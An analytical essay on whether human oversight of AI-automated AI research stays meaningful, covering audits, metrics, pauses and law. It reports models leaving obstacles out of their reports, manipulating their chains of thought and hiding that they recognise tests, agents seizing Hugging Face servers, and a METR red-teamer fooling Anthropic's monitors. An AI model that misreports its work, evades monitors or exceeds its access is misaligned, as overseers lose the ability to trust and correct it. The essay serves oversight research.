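People who have kept their skills may still stop using them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Lermen argues that people who watch a competent automated process tend to disengage, and check less once the first few rounds have turned out well. This is partly a reasonable response to good results. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious fault, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. A reviewer who never misses anything finds one fault about every 33 hours. If the agents improve to one fault in 1,000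 changes, the reviewer finds one about every 333 hours, or two months of full-time work.

Reviewers struggle to stay alert through long stretches without a fault, and a manager might well want to give them other work. But if each change is a tenth as likely to contain a fault and the agents make ten times as many changes, the company has as many faults to catch each week as before, even though the reviewers' experience of the agents has improved.

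Automation bias can vary, though. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of the bias. A company can therefore influence how carefully its staff review, provided it gives them the time.

### Seeing the work through the model's account

Researchers who cannot read most of the work often rely on a model to tell them what happened. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes in a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. In a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, Selsam adds that staff increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world", and admits, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, has said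 that staff have to ask a second copy of Astra to read the first one's output, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

A model's report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new training recipe on five sets of questions, and the file for the fifth set is missing. The agent runs the other four, gets scores of 80, 82, 78 and 84, and reports an average of 81. The model trained with the recipe would have scored 40 on the fifth set, which would have lowered the average to about 73. The report doesn't mention the missing file, so the researcher approves the recipe.

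OpenAI reported omissions of this type in its own models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model can thus behave better in general and still leave its overseer less well informed. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, so this fault seems fairly easy to fix once somebody knows about it.

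Checking only the final write-up is a weak defence. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers (84%) written by nine AI agents. Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. A person approving such papers would need access to the work behind them.

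Reviewers can also check a model's work by reading its chain of thought, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". According to Fortune (2026), advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their chain of thought, and models sometimes complete complex tasks without writing one. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which used probes to look for patterns in the model's internal activity. The probes detected signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, but the model stated this in only about 1%. Probes can raise false alarms, but someone who read only the text would have missed nearly all of these cases.

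Selsam is more pessimistic, concluding that as models get better at recognising when people are watching, their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they would behave unobserved. Selsam also fears that models may soon bias their advice on alignment, including advice on how to train their successors. Selsam's statement offers no measurements of such a bias, so this remains an informed worry.

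Heads of laboratories relied on their staff's summaries long before AI, and staff also leave out awkward details. An agent's logs are often more complete than a person's notes, and a suspicious researcher can open them. Relying on a summary matters more when the underlying evidence is a thousand pages of transcripts than when it is something short, like a training loss curve, because the researcher will probably ask another model to read the transcripts.

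### The cost of a slow reviewer

By Amdahl's law, careful human review takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. If a change takes nine days to develop and one day to review, skipping the review would save a tenth of the time. If agents cut development to one day and review still takes a day, skipping it would save half.

The gain seems larger still to a company that believes it is in a race. The Information reports that many researchers expect the first lab whose AI can greatly speed up AI research to be very hard to catch. Anthropic's June essay argues that if one company pauses alone, the main effect is to change who leads, and that a company that quietly continues while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The same reasoning applies to review on a smaller scale,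 because a company that reads every change carefully can't be sure that its competitors do.

Some groups don't plan to keep human review. Bodkin and colleagues point to a research agenda by Lu and colleagues to fully automate AI research without human inspection, and to a startup called Recursive that embraces recursive self-improvement. Both groups acknowledge that making such a system safe is an unsolved problem.

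Competitive pressure does not always stop companies from slowing down. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that its training jobs ran on and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The episode gives companies a selfish reason to check their agents' work, because poor oversight also delayed OpenAI. But this failure was public and embarrassing. A fault that made the next model slightly less honest would cause no outage, and a company that skipped the review might never trace the fault to that decision.

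OpenAI's data also show that research can move around a restriction. On 7 August the company limited work on Astra to more secure environments, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The controls held for Astra, but the total computing allocated to reinforcement learning hardly changed.

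### One person and one automated reviewer

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the person checks the work independently. Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer, applied to the company's past code changes, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Suppose that it catches a third of bugs in general, and that a person who reads a change properly catches half. The person's rate is an assumption, as nobody has published one for this work. If the two catch bugs independently, then

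share that slips through = (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/2) = 1/3

If the person simply approves whatever the reviewer passes, the second factor becomes 1 and two thirds of the bugs slip through. Between these extremes, a person may read only a fraction *q* of the changes and approve the rest. If bugs are equally common in both groups, then

share that slips through = 2/3 × (1 − *q*/2)

| Arrangement | Share of bugs that slips through |
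|---|---|
| A person alone, reading every change | 50% |
| Automated reviewer plus a person who reads every change | 33% |
| Automated reviewer plus a person who reads one change in five | 60% |
| Automated reviewer plus a person who approves whatever it passes | 67% |

With these numbers, if the automated reviewer leads the person to read fewer than half of the changes, the company would be better off without the tool and with a person who reads everything. The company could not see the difference in its records, because every change has a human approval in all four arrangements.

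The result depends on how often the person and the automated reviewer catch the same bugs. If the person would have caught every bug that the automated reviewer catches, half of the bugs slip through even when the person reads everything. If they never catch the same bug, only a sixth slip through. The one-third figure is also uncertain, because it comes from bugs that had already got past the checks in place at the time. Those bugs may have been unusually hard to spot, so the automated reviewer might catch more than a third of ordinary ones.

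If a better automated reviewer caught 90% of bugs, a person who approved everything would miss the other 10%, while one who read all the code and caught half of the remaining bugs would miss 5%. A company might reasonably decide that catching the extra 5% isn't worth the time. That reasoning works for ordinary bugs but fails for faults that the reviewer cannot recognise, perhaps because it is a copy of the model that wrote the code. If a person still catches half of the faults the reviewer misses, then trusting the reviewer instead of reading the code doubles the number of these faults that get through, from half to all of them.

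### Where human control still holds

OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Udinmwen quotes the company as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development". This is the best reply to the argument from volume, because a company makes few decisions about large training runs and can take days over each. An agent would also find it hard to start such a run in secret, because the company tracks projects that use that many chips. Despite the worries about perception, Selsam notes that models have not clearly removed the bottlenecks of designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments and deciding what to scale up.

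People who make the large decisions can change the direction of the work by cancelling a project, choosing a different goal or withholding a model. Their control gives much less protection against a fault inside an approved project. The executives who decide whether to scale up a training recipe don't read its code, and if the comparison used to justify it left out a failed test, they will approve it on misleading evidence.

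Slow review can also be a protection. If every change has to wait for a person, AI development cannot go faster than people can review, and the company has more time to notice problems between one model and the next. On this view, Anthropic's bottleneck is a benefit. But the protection lasts only while the wait is compulsory, and the company that decides whether to keep it is also the one it slows down. An outside rule requiring the wait would be more likely to last, because competitors would have to wait too.

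More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention, which suggests that researchers don't approve everything unread. These interventions are good evidence that people supervise agents when faults are visible, such as when a job crashes or an agent misunderstands its instructions. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the intervention rate doesn't distinguish someone who understands the code from someone who just sees a bad output and tells the agent to try again. Neither type of intervention would catch a plausible but wrong result.

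A falling intervention rate is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, including on the most open-ended tasks. This could be because Claude's work has improved or because staff have become less attentive. Anthropic also has evidence that Claude's success rates are rising, so better work probably explains much of the decline. To rule out declining attention, the company would have to plant known faults in agents' work and see whether people still notice them.

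Many industries supervise large volumes of work by checking only part of it. Financial auditors examine a sample of transactions, and factories test a few items from each batch. Random checks easily find common faults but usually miss rare ones. If only one change in a million contains deliberate sabotage, a random sample of 1,000 changes has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether agents are generally careful and whether people still understand the agents' work, but it is unlikely to catch a single disastrous change. Overseers can improve their chances by checking more of the riskiest changes, such as those to monitoring software or reward functions, provided they know which changes are risky. Overseers in other industries also have an advantage. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the rules for nuclear operators, drug manufacturers and accountants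 concern systems whose principles are well understood, whereas even a model's developers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

### Presence, understanding and the power to stop

"Human in the loop" can mean three separate things. A person may be present, meaning the work goes ahead only with their approval. They may understand the work well enough to explain it and notice when it is wrong. They may have the power to stop it, including the authority to keep it stopped when colleagues want to continue.

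A person can have presence, understanding or authority without having the other two. An engineer who approves whatever the automated reviewer passes is present but adds no understanding. An outside evaluator such as METR may understand a company's risks well but have no authority to halt its training. An executive can cancel a training run without being able to read its code.

Merely having a human present can even be harmful. Bodkin and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", which Madeleine Elish described in 2019, where a person is held responsible for a system that they can neither understand nor control. The person does nothing to prevent an accident but takes the blame for it, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a collision.

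The wording of the 2024 statement most clearly guarantees that a human is present. If an engineer clicks "approve" and an agent then builds a successor, the agent has explicit human approval, and requiring the engineer to start the job as well would meet the requirement for assistance. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", which is slightly too strong, since a person who understands little can still refuse, and having to wait for their decision slows the loop. But the scientists in Beijing plainly wanted more than a click. They saw that people cannot control systems that deceive them, since another of their red lines forbids AI systems that consistently cause designers or regulators to misjudge whether the systems could cross the other lines.

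People who can stop an AI system may still act too late if they don't understand in time what it is doing. In the July incident at OpenAI, the company could shut down its agents' environment at any time, but did so only on 20 July, nine days after the agents took control of Hugging Face's servers.

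## What could make human oversight count for more?

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the approver understands the work and can stop it in time. Comprehension audits are meant to test that understanding. Better measurements and outside evaluators can reveal what a company's own reviewers miss. Thresholds, pauses and waiting periods are meant to ensure that the work stops or slows when necessary. Few of these ideas have a track record. OpenAI has tried a pause and METR staff have worked inside Anthropic, but no frontier company has yet tried a comprehension audit.

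### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which technically trained outsiders choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it, much like the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. The auditors read the code and results beforehand, but they grade how well those people understand the work rather than the quality of the work.

An audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. A contribution can include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much AI did.

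The auditors follow the company's experiments, code changes and release plans. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of weak review, such as a large change with few human comments. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. In the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, the team may use software to find and display its work, but not AI to analyse it or produce answers.

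At least one person must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the research process in depth. The team also needs to know its results well, including any failures. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since no one in the industry understands this.

An audit could expose a misleading report, such as one in which an agent averages four test scores and leaves out a fifth test because its file was missing. The auditor would ask the researcher which tests the agent ran and what went wrong. A researcher who had read only the agent's report would not know about the missing file.

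However, under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of understanding. A team that knew about the missing test and used the training recipe anyway could still pass. Audits therefore help with ignorance about the work much more than with bad decisions.

| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team understands everything important that the auditors examined | Optional advice |
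| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less important part, or one left by a departed colleague | The team must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There is a significant gap in an important part | Every release that depends on the work stops, including internal use, until the team closes the gap |
| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in time | The work is on hold until it does |

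After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw releases that depend on the work. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions remain during the appeal. An ordinary approval step has no such consequence if the approver turns out not to have understood the change.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. One contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*. If the auditors choose *k* contributions at random and the failures are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. Therefore

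chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a chance of 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99%, of finding a failure. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach 99%, and 17 would find a failure only about 58% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers of audits:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
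|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise only 60% of failures, a true failure rate of 25% has the same effect as a rate of 15%, and the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure falls from 99% to 94%. The method can therefore tolerate imperfect auditors when poor understanding is common.

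A clean set of audits is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if 16% of a company's contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would all end in a pass about 5% of the time. A small programme can therefore show that a company still understands more than three quarters of its work, but not that it understands nearly all of it. To find rarer failures, auditors would have to rely on warning signs such as hurried reviews.

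A trial would cost little by the standards of a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that two full-time external auditors carry out 22 audits over three months. This would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company and its systems. At the same pace, 90 audits in three months would need about eight auditors. A halted release could cost far more than the audits, which gives managers a reason to prefer lenient auditors.

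In the trial, failures would not halt anything. The auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes, and Bodkin and colleagues want them to agree at least 90% of the time. Even if they agreed that often and found hardly any gaps, the trial could not show whether the staff understood their work very well or the questions were too easy.

The scheme could also turn engineers into scapegoats. A manager may tell them to approve agents' work faster than anyone could understand it, and an auditor may later find that they didn't understand it. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore bar the findings from affecting performance reviews and make a manager or executive responsible for fixing a failure. This helps, but coworkers will still know whose work stopped the release.

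Independence is harder to secure. The few organisations with enough expertise to examine frontier research depend on a few AI companies for access, and sometimes for income. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is a law that requires external audits and bars companies from choosing their own auditors. Such a law would also ease competitive pressure, since a company that stops a release after a failed audit would know that its rivals face the same rule.

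### Counting what oversight misses

Comprehension audits sample individual pieces of work, whereas overseers also need figures for the whole company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for what they call the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can affect both how much oversight is needed and how much is achieved. Agents produce more code and experiments to check, but they also leave detailed logs and free up researchers' time, which could help people check more. However, researchers may spend that time making models more capable, which would create still more work to oversee, so a company could fall further behind even if it checked more work every month.

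Several of the metrics concern this gap directly. Chan and colleagues also judge how hard they would be for a company to collect.

| Metric | What it would track | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far important choices depend on AI | Among the easiest to start with |
| Researchers' use of time | How much time people spend on checking and other work | Among the easiest to start with |
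| AI permission lists | What agents may read, change or start | Among the easiest to start with |
| AI subversion incidents | Cases in which AI undermined the research process or its controls | Somewhat more |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Which defects got past review, and how | The most |

In a retrospective, a company takes the defects it has already found and establishes whether a person, a model or both reviewed each faulty change, how serious the defect was and how long it went unnoticed. Suppose people reviewed 2,000 changes in one quarter, and 30 later proved faulty. Another 8,000 changes had only an automated review, and 200 of these proved faulty. The defect rates are 1.5% and 2.5%, so human review seems to remove two fifths of the defects that would otherwise remain. If people review the riskiest changes, the true benefit is larger.

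A retrospective on known defects would show far more about oversight than the share of changes with a human approval, which can stay at 100% while reviewers stop reading. But it would miss defects that nobody found, such as a hidden trait in training data or successful sabotage. Chan and colleagues also recommend testing oversight by directing an AI system to undermine research and counting how often the company's controls catch it. This gives the company some evidence about faults it would not otherwise discover.

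Chan and colleagues want companies to compare how much automation speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. Safety research may benefit less because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. If so, safety research would fall behind even at a company that put equal effort into automating both.

Companies may object that some of these figures would help competitors or reveal what individual employees do. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive figures only to auditors or government officials, who could publish totals for the whole industry. A metric alone also doesn't stop anything. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some similar figures, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said what value would make it limit its work, and that none of the published figures covers how well staff understand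 what agents produce.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can check a company's figures and look for problems its staff have overlooked or would rather not report. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report.

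An evaluator who works inside a company can also test its defences directly. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

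This conclusion depends on models having to plan in text that a monitor can read. OpenAI has since reported that it can rely less and less on its models' chains of thought. If a model can plan such an attack without writing the plan down, the more relevant result is that the researcher succeeded with modest effort. The test would then need to be repeated for each new generation of models.

Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic also wants governments to require such access. The terms have varied so far. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who began it before the company announced its new arrangements for evaluators and expected future reviews to have different terms. METR published its November study of acceleration with a table of the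 evidence it could and could not discuss.

An evaluator with more access can make a better-informed judgement, but others may still be unable to check it, as the redactions in that study showed. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it might be better to give the full report to a government body with its own experts, so that someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator can examine the argument.

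Embedded evaluators also need a way to act on what they find. If they can only publish a warning, its effect depends on how the company, its customers or a government responds.

### A threshold at twice the speed

A company can decide in advance what result will make it change course. Anthropic has done this for the automation of AI research, in the version of its safety policy that took effect in July 2026. According to Cotra, the test requires Anthropic to observe or expect that its models are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that this is due to automation rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

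The threshold is an early warning because progress can double while people still lead most of the work. In its review of the February report, METR had criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. If the threshold were set at full automation, the company might have little time to react once it was reached.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. By November, Anthropic had stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. METR judged it plausible that month that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

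These positions are closer than they appear, because Anthropic's private estimate in August was already just below 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". No available method is precise enough to distinguish between them.

"Twice as fast" can mean twice the earlier rate or twice the rate without AI. Suppose that progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI accounts for only 44% of the increase, as Tadepalli's argument implies, the factor is about 1.3. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its earlier pace even if AI alone sped up progress by much less than a factor of two.

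Policies need to state what happens when the evidence is this uncertain. A company could agree to take precautions once there was, for example, a one in four chance that it had crossed the line. It would then sometimes act too early and waste time and money. Requiring clear proof would be worse, because the acceleration could continue for months while experts argued about the measurement.

Researchers disagree about whether red lines for automated AI research can work. Of the 25 AI researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed in 2025, 14 ranked such research as a serious or primary risk, but many of the 25 doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, said that as a line becomes more concrete, it becomes "more decoupled" from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

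Anthropic's revision illustrates this trade-off. Mowshowitz observes on the blog thezvi that the company has replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. A vague threshold such as "AI can do the work of a researcher" is close to what people fear, but the developer of almost any model could argue that it has not been met. Outsiders can check a precise threshold, but progress could stay at 1.9 times the old rate while agents took over every important decision. Relying on one imperfect measure is probably less safe than combining several, such as acceleration, the share of work that AI leads and the results of comprehension audits.

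### What happened when OpenAI paused

After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Other research continued or restarted under stricter controls. In mid-August, after the pause ended, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that the models behaved well.

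OpenAI used the pause to introduce a stronger system for stopping its agents. Small detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

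Under the new rules, uncertainty is enough to stop agents, whereas most forms of monitoring let them keep working until somebody shows that something is wrong. In July, nine days passed between the agents' capture of Hugging Face's servers and the shutdown. A serious alert should now lead to a decision in about an hour, provided the detectors pick up the problem. Too many false alarms could still undermine the system, because staff who are constantly interrupted have a reason to dismiss alerts quickly.

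OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. It also reports that the new security requirements have come at great cost and delayed its frontier research. A company under pressure from competitors might not accept these burdens unless it had just suffered a public failure.

OpenAI's August restriction on its Astra models did less to slow research as a whole, since other models took up about 85% of the chips it freed. The percentages OpenAI published also reveal the overall effect. If Astra-class work used *A* chips before the restriction and other models used *O*, then

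0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

So *O* was about 2.9 times *A*, and the initial total was 3.9 × *A*. The restriction left 15% of 0.592 × *A* chips unused, or about 0.09 × *A*, which reduced the total by only about 2%.

The restriction was meant to contain Astra's possible hacking abilities, and work on weaker models is less dangerous in that respect. But a limit on one model will do little to slow AI development while researchers can use the same chips for another. OpenAI says that discussions of pace should cover what happens to the computing power that a restriction frees. A rule could reserve those chips for safety work or limit total research computing.

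### A compulsory wait before the next round

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it lets a much stronger model help build the next one. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

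The cost of the wait depends on how useful the new model is. During the wait, the company can still use the old model for research. If the wait lasts *w* days and development goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

delay to the next generation = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

A 90-day wait delays development by 15 days if the new model would make it 1.2 times as fast, 45 days if it would double the speed and 81 days if it would increase it tenfold. These figures hold if the old model could not finish the next generation within the wait. The rule therefore slows development little when models improve gradually and most when they improve suddenly. Even if models could build their successors in days, a 90-day wait at each step would allow only about four new generations a year to join the work.

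The waiting period also gives people time to check the new model before it shapes the next one. METR published its study of acceleration 85 days after its staff started work at Anthropic, and the proposed trial of comprehension audits would take three months. Ninety days is barely enough for either, and 60 is too short. Evaluators would need to know the company's systems before the wait began.

Much depends on how the rule defines "much stronger". If it requires comparing each model only with the previous one, a company could make the same progress in many small steps and never have to wait. It would be safer to compare each new model with the last one that completed a full review. That requires a good measure of capability, but models already score close to the maximum on many benchmarks.

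Bodkin and colleagues cite a related August 2026 plan by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which combines a mandatory delay before a model can work on AI research with a cap on computing power for capabilities research. The cap would address the substitution seen at OpenAI. It might also slow progress more than the delay would, if Tadepalli is right that research computing explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

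Some employees of AI companies also support slowing down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and that the letter falls well short of a binding commitment. It is still evidence that many people who do this work don't trust their employers to set the pace alone.

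OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also asks for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that it appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report on how much work its agents now do. The two are compatible if Pachocki thinks a company can't safely slow down by itself, but they also show that calling for restraint commits people to very little.

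The most serious practical objection to a pause is that rivals may not stop. Nick Moës, who directs the policy organisation The Future Society, argues that a pause has to cover the whole industry. According to eWeek, Moës warns that if OpenAI slows down and others continue, it risks being "replaced by Anthropic". A US law could deal with that case, but it would not bind developers in China or elsewhere. A single delay shorter than the American lead would not let them catch up, but several in a row could.

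David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a different objection. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to restrain. Large companies can afford embedded evaluators and extra monitoring more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic would be helping to write the rules for its own market. The objection applies less well to the waiting period, which most burdens a company whose new model is much stronger than earlier ones. That company is more likely to be a leader such as Anthropic than a small challenger.

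The suspicion has some basis in Anthropic's other lobbying. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the company's leaked draft of a federal bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Companies can sincerely want some regulation and still prefer a version that removes stricter or less convenient rules. Legislators could reduce this risk by having independent experts set the thresholds and by applying the most expensive duties only to companies at the frontier.

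### What the law already requires

California law already regulates how developers use frontier models internally. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.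 These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, which makes them similar to the confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring counts as such an incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Act protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

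The Act partly closes the gap left by rules that apply only when a company releases a model, but it lets the company decide what its own framework requires. It doesn't require anyone to understand the code an agent writes, or require a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The Act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a fault that makes each model slightly less honest than the last would probably not appear in the reports.

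The penalties are also small. A violation can cost up to $1 million, while by one estimate Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. The threshold of 10^26 operations could also become a poor guide to which models are dangerous, because better algorithms let companies train equally capable models with less computing power. New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027, so large developers will soon have to satisfy more than one state unless Congress overrides the state laws.
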